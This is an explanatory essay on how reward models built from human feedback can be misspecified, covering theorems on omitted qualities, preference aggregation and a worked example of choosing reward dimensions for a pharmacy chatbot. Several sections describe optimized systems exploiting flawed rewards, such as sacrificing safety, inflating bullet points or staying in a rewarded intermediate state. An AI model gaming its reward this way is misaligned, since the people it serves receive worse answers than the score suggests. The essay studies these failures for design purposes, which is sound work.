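Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved what happens in the long run when a reward leaves out something people care about. Their model makes four assumptions:

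- People care about $L$ attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better.
- Resources are limited, so the attributes compete with one another. Each has a lowest possible level.
- The reward depends on fewer than $L$ attributes and rises with each one it includes.
- The system keeps going until the reward gets as close as possible to its maximum.

If the system settles into a final state, every attribute that the reward omits is at its lowest level. If one were higher, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward includes, so the reward would not yet be at its maximum.

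Suppose an answer has two qualities, $a$ and $b$, with $a+b=1$, and its value to people is $\sqrt a+\sqrt b$. An even split gives the highest value, 1.41. A system rewarded only for $a$ ends at $a=1$ and $b=0$, where the value is 1, 29 percent below the maximum. If the value is instead $\sqrt a+\ln b$, it falls without limit as $b$ approaches zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers the second kind of case. It gives a condition under which leaving out any attribute can cause an arbitrarily large loss, provided that the attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, setting aside the lowest levels, the possible states worth at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set for every $u$. Roughly, this means that no gain elsewhere can make up for an attribute that keeps falling.

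The loss may not appear immediately. If the system in the square-root example starts at $a=0.2$, training on $a$ alone first raises the value from 1.34 to 1.41. The value drops below its starting point only once $a$ passes 0.8, so a developer who checks early would see an improvement. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example, a recommendation system that optimizes advertising revenue and engagement quality also helps at first, but ends up worse than it started because content diversity and community well-being suffer.

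The theorem's assumptions don't always fit language models. If people valued $a+b$ instead, every split would be worth the same and leaving out $b$ would do no harm. Qualities may also compete less than the theorem assumes. Completeness competes with brevity, but a writer can often make an answer clearer without making it less correct. And developers usually stop training early, or penalize a system for moving far from where it started. Still, Dong and colleagues cite work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that the gap between a learned reward and the true one grew smoothly with more optimization.

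### Qualities that share one score

A reward with too few factors can still include every quality. If substance and style correlate strongly, the one remaining factor includes both, but it fixes how much of one makes up for a loss in the other. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neth criticized the earlier theorem for leaving out rewards like this, which respond to everything people care about but make the wrong trade-offs.

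Such a reward can be as bad as one with a missing quality. In the square-root example, a reward of $2a+b$ includes both qualities, but it is highest at $a=1$ and $b=0$, where the value is again only 1. The shape of the reward matters as much as the weights. With the same weights, $2\sqrt a+\sqrt b$ leads to $a=0.8$, where the value is only 5 percent below its maximum.

Cross and colleagues prove a general version for bounded sets of possible states. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. There is a reward that rises with every attribute and still drives the value down to $\eta$ or lower if and only if some efficient state has a value of $\eta$ or less. In their restaurant example, a system rewarded for meals served and customer satisfaction may sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

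The correlation of 0.8 between substance and style describes only the answers that annotators rated, so it doesn't guarantee that training will improve both. If a system can raise style by three points with the effort it takes to raise substance by one, a reward that adds the two will favor style.

Held-out accuracy wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. Cross and colleagues show that a reward can agree with people about every state except one and still be catastrophic, if it gives the worst state the highest score. Suppose we rank 1,000 answers perfectly but put the worst one on top. Only 999 of the 499,500 possible pairs are wrong, so the reward is 99.8 percent accurate, yet a system that picks the highest-scoring answer would always pick the worst. Picking at random from the top 1 percent would reduce the chance to one in ten. Cross and colleagues recommend such designs, called quantilizers.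 They prove that catastrophic rewards exist but not that training is likely to produce them, and they expect most natural rewards that pass a strict test to be fine.

### People who share one reward

A developer can also count too few dimensions of disagreement between people. Suppose nine in ten readers would find a medical answer slightly better without a warning, a difference worth 1 point to each of them. The tenth needs the warning, which is worth 20 points to them. Averaged over readers, the answer with the warning is 1.1 points better. But if everyone chooses as in the Bradley–Terry model, the answer without the warning wins 66 percent of the comparisons, and the fitted reward puts it 0.65 points ahead, because even a very strong preference can't count for more than one vote.

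Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell call a fact like the reader's need for a warning a hidden context. As Freedman reports, they proved that standard RLHF implicitly ranks answers by Borda count, which scores each answer by how often it beats the others. Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, but B has the highest Borda count because it also beats C every time:

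| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A single reward therefore puts B first, although 60 people prefer A. Without C, A would have won. These people differ on only one dimension, and a system that identified that dimension could give everyone their first choice. But the result depends on how developers collect the votes. Dong and colleagues cite a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF follows the majority if one person labels each comparison.

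The number of dimensions also affects whether majorities are consistent. In 1948 Duncan Black showed that majority votes don't form cycles when everyone's ideal lies on one line and, of two options on the same side of their ideal, people prefer the closer one. With two dimensions, cycles can occur. According to Dong and colleagues, Liu and colleagues proved in 2025 that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows. That result must depend on how preferences are distributed, and the cycles Xing measured in Chatbot Arena votes were tiny.

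Some researchers measure the loss from pooling by its distortion, which is the best achievable average value divided by the average value people actually get. If the worse answer is worth zero to each reader in the medical example, the averages are 2.0 with the warning and 0.9 without it, so the distortion is 2.2. If the warning were worth 200 points to the readers who need it, the distortion would be 22, but the vote would still be 66 percent against the warning. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang brought this measure to AI alignment in 2025.

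In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty and colleagues proved that a single reward can't adequately represent sufficiently diverse preferences. They proposed learning a reward for each group and training the system for whichever group does worst. With too few groups, the readers who need a warning may be lumped in with the majority. With too many, one group may consist of noise, and the system could end up being trained mainly to satisfy it.

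Real disagreements may be much milder than these. When Eldagla and colleagues gave each person their own weights, predictions didn't measurably improve. But rare, strong needs hardly affect average accuracy, so that result doesn't show that pooling is safe for the tenth reader.

### When one quality becomes two

Suppose an analysis splits the four style ratings, out of the twelve, into two factors of two. Ratings of the same quality correlate at 0.49, so each new score, an average of two ratings, has a reliability of only 0.66, compared with 0.79 for the average of all four.

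The split can also change the reward. If a developer gives every factor equal weight, the split raises style's share of the weight from a third to a half, although nobody decided that style should matter more. Freedman picks a voting rule that isn't affected by near-copies of a candidate answer, but an equal-weight reward is affected by near-copies of a quality.

Analysts also tend to name each factor. *Risky Business* warns that this creates concepts that have no basis in reality and fail to replicate in other groups of people. Comparing how two factors relate to other variables may not reveal that they are halves of the same quality. According to *Risky Business*, ratings with different distributions can correlate differently with a third variable even when they measure the same thing.

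In the earlier example of easy and hard questions about correctness, suppose an expert accepts only the ten answers that passed the hard question. The expert's verdicts have a correlation of 1 with the results of the hard question but 0.11 with those of the easy one. An analyst could take this as proof that the two questions measure different qualities, although both depend only on correctness.

### Rewards for things nobody values

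A small reward for the wrong thing can change a system's behavior completely. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent collects a large reward $M$ when it reaches its goal, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state. Suppose the reward model also gives $M/20$ for every step the agent spends in an intermediate state on the way to the goal. If a round trip to the goal takes more than about 20 steps, the agent collects more reward by staying in the intermediate state forever.

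Human feedback could easily produce such a reward. People like answers that cite sources, mostly because sources help make an answer correct. An analysis that keeps many factors may reward citations separately from correctness. However, the example is about agents that act over many steps, and a system that writes a single answer can't wait at an intermediate step.

Freedman argues that a jury of personalized reward models may resist this kind of exploitation, because a system that exploits a flaw in one juror's reward would lose support from the others. This works if the jurors have different flaws. But Freedman's jurors weight the same few functions differently, so a flaw in one function affects every juror that gives it positive weight. When LoRe's functions all converged on stray punctuation, jurors built from them would have had the same flaw.

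### Does regularization make extra dimensions harmless?

Defenders of large models can reply that there is no need to count dimensions, because regularization (penalizing large weights during training) will keep the weights on useless dimensions close to zero.

This is mostly right for predicting choices with enough data. Even without a penalty, a direction that nobody cares about gets only a small weight by chance. With $n$ comparisons, each such direction adds about $4/n$ to the variance of the reward difference between two answers, so $d$ of them add about $4d/n$. The last column shows how far the resulting error would typically move a choice that should be 50–50.

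| Extra directions | Comparisons | Typical error in reward | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 550,000 | 0.12 | 53% |
| 2,048 | 20,000 | 0.64 | 65% |
| 8 | 50 | 0.80 | 69% |

The first row uses the size of Luo and colleagues' dataset, and the last could be one person's weights in a personalized model. Eight personal weights fitted to 50 comparisons contain more noise than 2,048 shared weights fitted to half a million. If someone's real tastes typically change the reward by only 0.3 points, most of what the model learns about that person is chance. A penalty helps, but mainly by making the model personalize less. Giving the weights and functions too much freedom can cause overfitting, as it did in LoRe.

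Regularization is much less reliable once a system optimizes the reward. The harm from a spurious feature depends on its weight multiplied by how far the system can push it, and the training data show only the weight. Suppose a system divides its effort between a quality people value and bullet points they don't care about. Spending a share $a$ of the effort on the valued quality produces $\sqrt a$ of it, and the reward adds 0.1 for every bullet point. If the remaining effort could produce at most two bullet points, the reward would be

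$$\sqrt a+0.2(1-a),$$

which is highest at $a=1$. The system would ignore bullet points, so the extra dimension would be harmless. If it could produce 20 bullet points, the second term would be $2(1-a)$. The best share for the reward would then be $a=1/16$, and the value to people would fall from 1 to 0.25.

A stronger penalty that halved the weight would raise the value only to 0.5. The system would ignore bullet points completely only if the weight were at most 0.025, a quarter of its original size. If the training answers contained few bullet points, a weight of 0.1 would hardly have affected held-out accuracy, so cross-validation would give no reason to choose such a strong penalty.

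Regularization also can't remove a feature that really predicts choices in the training data. In the earlier example with only answers A, B and C, the best answer was the only bulleted one, so collecting more of the same comparisons would strengthen the association between bullets and better answers. If developers choose the penalty using held-out data with the same flaw, as in the formatting error, the penalty that scores best will preserve the flaw.

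### Which mistake costs more?

When describing feedback, keeping too few factors is usually worse than keeping too many, because an analyst can merge factors that look alike but has no record of one that was left out. The simulations support this, although they used questionnaires, and nobody has shown that the same differences hold for ratings of AI answers. Extra factors do more harm when people treat each one as a discovery, especially in datasets that rate only a few qualities, as most feedback datasets do.

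How much each mistake hurts predictions depends on the amount of data. By the approximation above, a new direction improves predictions if it changes the reward by more than about $2/\sqrt n$ in a typical comparison. With 4,000 comparisons, this threshold is 0.03 points, enough to change a 50 percent chance to 50.8 percent. With 50 comparisons from one person, it is 0.28 points, enough to change a 50 percent chance to 57 percent. Keeping too few dimensions therefore hurts predictions more in a reward model trained on a large pooled dataset, and keeping too many hurts them more when estimating one person's preferences.

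Missing a quality is probably the more dangerous mistake when the system can sacrifice that quality to improve others and there is no limit to how bad the result could be. Safety is one such quality, and a stopping rule can easily miss it when dangerous answers are rare. A spurious dimension does more harm when the system can easily raise it almost without limit, as with the bullet points. These conclusions come from mathematical models. To test them, researchers would have to train otherwise identical systems on rewards with different numbers of dimensions and have people judge the results.

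Developers are more likely to notice a spurious dimension than a missing one. A spurious dimension's score is part of the reward, so they can watch it climb during training and read the answers that score highest. The reward can keep rising while a missing quality gets worse, because that quality has no score.

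## How should one choose the number for a real dataset?

Choosing a number starts before the analyst runs any stopping rule and ends with a decision about costs.

To illustrate the steps, suppose an online pharmacy has 200 chatbot answers, each to a different customer's question. Ten annotators rate every answer from 1 to 5 on nine scales, three each for accuracy, clarity and safety, and give it an overall score. The pharmacy wants to know how many separate scores its reward should contain.

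### Name the table and the purpose

Before computing anything, the pharmacy should write down what the rows and columns are and how it will use the number. Here each row is an answer and each column is one of the nine ratings, so the number describes how answers differ, not how annotators differ. Writing this down first makes it harder to look at the results and then pick the table that gives the number people hoped for. The description is too vague if two colleagues could build different tables from it, as they could from "Preferences have three dimensions."

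The purpose also affects which answers to collect. The pharmacy is building a training target, so the reward must respond to dangerous advice even if such advice is rare. If 198 of the 200 answers are harmless, the safety ratings hardly vary, so no rule can find a safety factor. The pharmacy should therefore add answers with known safety problems before it starts.

### Look for formatting and length artefacts

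A formatting error can look like the strongest dimension in the data, as it did in LoRe's preprocessing. To check for this in comparison data, the analyst can swap winners and losers at random before formatting them. Accuracy should then fall to 50 percent. The analyst also needs to check separately for an effect of length. Eldagla and colleagues tried always choosing the longer answer on 66,540 held-out comparisons. This was right 50.8 percent of the time by word count and 49.6 percent by character count, so length explains almost none of those choices.

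If the data are ratings, the analyst can subtract what answer length predicts from each column and count the factors again. Suppose length correlates at 0.3 with all nine of the pharmacy's ratings. Removing its effect lowers the first eigenvalue from 5.09 to 4.70. If this changed the number of factors, the pharmacy should report both counts, because longer answers may really be better.

Question format can also create a factor. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. In some cases, benchmarks with the same task structure or score format correlated more strongly with one another than with benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. If the pharmacy had used yes-or-no questions for safety and five-point scales for everything else, a "safety" factor might only reflect the format.

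### Choose the correlation and count the independent rows

The pharmacy can use ordinary correlations because each of its scores is the average of ten five-point ratings, which can take 41 values. If it had one yes-or-no rating per answer, it would have to choose between ordinary and tetrachoric correlations. *Refactor Analysis* (Hardy, 2026) tests this choice by fitting a one-factor model with each type of correlation, using it to predict blocks of the table whose rows and columns were both held out, and comparing the errors. Across 200 public datasets of yes-or-no answers, how well one factor fitted the correlations was a poor guide to how well it predicted the answers. The quadrant correlation, an older measure based on whether two variables fall on the same side of their medians, gave the best predictions, ahead of both ordinary and tetrachoric correlations. Hardy tested only one-factor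 models, so the results don't show which correlation is best for choosing between two factors and three.

Negative eigenvalues and a factor that contains only the hardest questions are warning signs. If the number of factors changes with the type of correlation, the analyst should report that too.

The pharmacy has 2,000 completed rating forms but only 200 answers. Since it is counting the ways answers differ, it should average the ten forms for each answer and set the number of rows in its software to 200. Related data should also be kept together when splitting or resampling. Desai and colleagues resampled whole families of related models instead of single models. Eldagla and colleagues held out whole prompts in their simulated data, because otherwise the same answers would appear in both the training and test sets, and a model could memorize which ones win.

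### Check how many factors the form can show

Nine ratings leave enough degrees of freedom to test models with up to five factors. But a factor needs about three ratings of its own before an analyst can trust it, so this form can show three at most. A fourth factor with only one or two ratings, or a Heywood case, would mean that the pharmacy is trying to extract more factors than the form can support.

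A shorter questionnaire may support fewer factors. In *semanticfa*, the software kept five factors when it analyzed the wording of the 50 personality questions. It also produced a 25-question version that matched the five intended traits well, but parallel analysis of that version kept only three factors.

The number of rows matters too. Goretzko recommends at least 400 because nobody can be sure beforehand that the loadings will be high, but the pharmacy has 200.

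### Run rules that err in opposite directions

With length removed, the pharmacy's eigenvalues are 4.70, 0.74, 0.66 and six more between 0.58 and 0.40. The pharmacy runs AIC and both the component and common-factor versions of parallel analysis. The component version tends to miss correlated factors, and AIC tends to keep too many factors. The last column shows the results of entering the number of forms instead of the number of answers.

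| Rule | 200 rows | 2,000 rows (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel analysis, components | 1 | 1 |
| Parallel analysis, common factors | 1 | 3 |
| AIC | 1 | 5 |

With 200 rows, adding a second factor improves AIC's measure of fit by about 14 points, which is less than the 16-point penalty for the extra parameters. With 2,000 rows, the improvement appears to be about 140 points, so choosing by AIC leads to the largest number of factors that can be tested.

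If the rules had disagreed when run with the correct number of rows, the pharmacy should have reported the range of answers. In *semanticfa*'s example, the rules tied between five and six factors, and the software kept five because of its tie-breaking rule. "Five or six" describes that evidence better than "five". A very wide range means the data don't determine the number of factors.

### Simulate the dataset with known counts

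All three rules now give one factor, which looks decisive. But rules can agree because the dataset is too small for any of them to find a second factor. To find out, the pharmacy can simulate datasets like its own:

1. Generate 200 answers from a model with one factor, and choose loadings and correlations that produce eigenvalues like the real ones.
2. Add ten annotators with realistic errors and overall impressions, and round their ratings to the same five-point scale, with similar shares of ones, twos and so on.
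3. Delete the same entries that are missing from the real table, if there are any.
4. Average the ratings, run the same rules and record the results.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times, then do the same with two factors and with three.

Suppose the pharmacy gets these results:

| Factors in the simulated data | Datasets in which all the rules keep one | Probability of this count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 850 of 1,000 | 0.5 |
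| 2 | 510 of 1,000 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 340 of 1,000 | 0.2 |

The last column assumes that the three possible numbers of factors were equally likely beforehand. By Bayes' rule, each probability is then the number of matching datasets divided by the total, 1,700. The rules' agreement makes one factor the most likely answer, but that answer is wrong half the time. Suppose instead that the pharmacy started with a probability of one half for three factors, because it wrote the form to measure three qualities, and one quarter for each of the other numbers. The probability of three factors would then be 0.33 instead of 0.2.

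These probabilities are reliable only if the simulations resemble the real data. Three factors must correlate at about 0.9 to produce a first eigenvalue of 4.70 when ratings within each group correlate at 0.5. If the pharmacy simulated factors that correlate at 0.5, AIC would nearly always find more than one, so its finding of one factor in the real data would look like proof that only one exists. But the simulated datasets would have a first eigenvalue of about 3.5, too low to match the real data. Adding a few minor factors also helps, since simulations without them make some rules look too reliable.

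### Try other answers, annotators and prompts

A factor that matters should appear again in new data. Goretzko tested four rules on 19 sets of personality ratings, including repeated measurements of the same people and measurements of different groups. A rule was more likely to give the same number of factors on the next measurement if its number had stayed the same across 100 random resamples of the first measurement. When new data aren't available, resampling can therefore warn that a number may not hold up. Parallel analysis repeated its number exactly in 7.7 percent of cases, the empirical Kaiser criterion in 46.2 percent and the Factor Forest in 61.5 percent. These percentages match 1, 6 and 8 cases out of 13, so the ranking of the rules is uncertain.

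Goretzko adds that replicating a wrong structure has no value. For example, a rule that always gave one factor would replicate perfectly. The pharmacy gets one factor again when it splits its answers into two halves of 100, but the rules are even less sensitive with 100 rows, so this result hardly changes the probabilities. Splitting the annotators into two groups of five is more useful, because it keeps all 200 answers. If a safety factor appeared in one group's ratings but not the other's, it would probably reflect how those five people rate.

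The analyst should compare the factors themselves as well as their number, since two halves of a dataset can each give three factors, but those from one half may barely resemble those from the other. This comparison needs different data, because refitting the model to the same data can make the factors look more stable than they are. When Eldagla and colleagues repeated their fit with ten random starting points, the shared preference direction barely moved (an average cosine of 0.9999), but with five different splits of the data, the cosine fell to 0.86. The direction they learned from PRISM also predicted choices in Community Alignment less well than the reward model they had started from, so new prompts and new people are a much harder test than a new random split.

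### Shuffle who gave which label

To find out whether annotators differ from one another, the pharmacy needs a different comparison. It can keep each answer's ten forms together but shuffle which annotator filled in which form. This removes only each annotator's consistent tendencies and leaves the answers and the disagreements about them unchanged.

In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of shuffle to explanations that four annotators had written for the same items. The annotators' writing habits, such as the length of their explanations, differed much more in the real data than in 5,000 shuffled versions. Finding such habits takes many annotations per person. A classifier identified which of the four annotators was the writer 57 percent of the time from one annotation and 96 percent of the time from the average of 50.

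For the pharmacy, the steps are:

1. Subtract each annotator's average from their ratings, so that generosity doesn't count as a difference in values.
2. For each annotator, estimate how much weight accuracy, clarity and safety have in the overall score.
3. Measure how much these weights vary between annotators.
4. Shuffle the forms within each answer 1,000 times, and repeat steps 2 and 3 each time.

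If 220 of the 1,000 shuffles give at least as much variation as the real data, the pharmacy has no good evidence that its annotators weigh the qualities differently. But with only ten annotators, it could easily miss a rare need among its customers.

Shuffling within the same answers is essential, because a shuffle that also changes the topic can make a model seem to have learned more about individuals than it has. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, studied a model that sorts news articles into categories using six earlier articles from the user's history. Replacing the history with a random user's, which is also about other topics, lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points. With the history of a user who had similar articles, the loss was 3.6 points, and with a history assembled from other people's articles to match the topics and wording, it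 was 0.9.

They also found that the right baseline is a model trained without personal information. Hiding the history from a model that had learned to use it lowered its score by 4.8 points, but a model trained without histories scored only 2.3 points lower than the one trained with them. *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (2026) reports a similar gap for recommender systems. Giving users each other's weights lowered some models' scores by about 1.2 points, but personal weights didn't help even the least active users, who seemed to have the most to gain.

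The comparison is cleaner when several people have judged the same items. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) predicted each person's judgments from examples of their earlier ones, then checked whether examples from other people worked as well. A person's own examples predicted better for 20 of 21 people on helpfulness and for 15 of 21 on harmlessness. If own examples had no advantage, they would do better for 15 or more people about 4 percent of the time, and for 20 or more about once in 100,000. The advantage was negligible with one example and grew with more, as expected if the model is learning about the person.

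Tests of whether people differ at all are well established. *A Note on Permutation Tests for Variance Components* (Fitzmaurice, Lipsitz and Ibrahim, 2007) proposed one that shuffles which group each observation belongs to. To apply it to human feedback, each annotator's labels can be treated as a group. *Permutation-based variance component test in generalized linear mixed model* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2015) reported that this test keeps false positives at the intended rate with yes-or-no data. *Permutation Tests for Random Effects in Linear Mixed Models* (Lee and Braun, 2012) extended the idea to continuous data in which people differ in several ways at once.

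Counting the dimensions of disagreement is harder. When every person has rated every item, one can use a method from food science that Endrizzi, Gasperi and colleagues describe in *Permutation testing for validating PCA*. It finds one component of the ratings at a time, removes it, shuffles what is left, and tests whether the next component is larger than chance would produce. When 125 people rated six apple juices that varied in sugar and acid, the test found two components. Ratings of six juices can have at most five components, however many people taste them.

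For a sparse table of choices between AI answers, an analyst could similarly add one personal dimension at a time to a reward model and keep it if it improves held-out predictions more with the real labels than with shuffled ones. From the second dimension on, the comparison data should contain the dimensions already found, as in NEST. This extends the logic of parallel analysis, but it isn't an established test. It also requires several people to have judged the same pairs, which rarely happens in PRISM.

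A simpler check can show whether one dimension is enough. If people differ only in how cautious they are, ranking them by how likely they are to choose the cautious answer should give the same order for every question. *Using Probabilistic Stated Preference Analyses to Understand Actual Choices* (2023) describes a test of this property, which is called rank invariance. If the order changes between questions by more than measurement error can explain, people differ on at least two dimensions.

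The number of shuffles needed depends on the purpose. Zeng and colleagues report that analysts usually use 1,000 to 2,000, though some have found 200 or 500 enough. In *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?*, increasing the number from five to twenty changed the average gap by at most 0.11 points. Five shuffles may therefore be enough to estimate an average, but they can't give a p-value below 1/6.

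### Choose by cost

The pharmacy's simulations gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for one, two and three factors. Suppose each missed factor adds a loss of 5 and each extra one adds a loss of 1, because a reward without safety could do serious harm while an unnecessary score mostly wastes effort. If the pharmacy keeps one factor, its expected loss is 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.5. The table shows the other cases.

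| Factors kept | Missed costs 5, extra costs 1 | Missed costs 1, extra costs 5 | Both cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 6.5 | 1.3 |

The pharmacy should therefore keep three factors, even though every rule gave one factor and three is the least likely number. If the costs were reversed, it should keep one, and if they were equal, keeping one or two would be equally good.

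There is a shortcut. Adding a factor to the $k$ already kept is worthwhile if

$$P(\text{more than } k \text{ factors})>\frac{\text{cost of an extra factor}}{\text{cost of an extra factor}+\text{cost of a missed factor}}.$$

With costs of 5 and 1, the right side is 1/6. The probability of more than two factors is 0.2, which is slightly higher, so the third factor is just worth keeping. If a missed factor cost less than four times as much as an extra one, the pharmacy should stop at two. When a small change in the costs would change the answer, as it would here, the report should include that fact.

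The Factor Forest gives such probabilities directly. Goretzko gives the example of a dataset with a 44 percent chance of two factors and a 38 percent chance of three, and advises checking such a close result with another rule. Goretzko also considers training the model to avoid missing factors, but expects it would then often suggest too many. It seems better to estimate the probabilities without that preference and weigh the possible errors afterwards, since the same error may matter more to some users than to others.

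The pharmacy could also collect more data. If there are three factors that correlate at 0.9, a chi-square test on 200 answers has a 37 percent chance of rejecting a one-factor model. With about 440 answers, the chance would be 80 percent.

### A checklist for other people's claims

Readers can ask most of the same questions about a published number, if the paper reports enough detail. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* makes this fairly easy because it names its stopping rule, plots the eigenvalues, and explains why it leaves out the borderline sixth factor.

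- What are the rows and columns, and how many of the rows are independent?
- Did the researchers estimate the number or set it in advance, and what was the largest number they could have found?
- Which version of which stopping rule did they use, and what does a rule with the opposite bias give?
- Could length, formatting or the wording of the questions produce the same dimensions?
- Can the rule recover a known number from simulated data of the same size, sparsity and format?
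- Do the same dimensions appear with other answers, annotators and prompts?
- If the claim is about differences between people, does the effect disappear when someone shuffles the labels within each item? Does the personalized model beat a shared model trained separately?
- What will people use the number for, and would it be worse for them if it were too high or too low?
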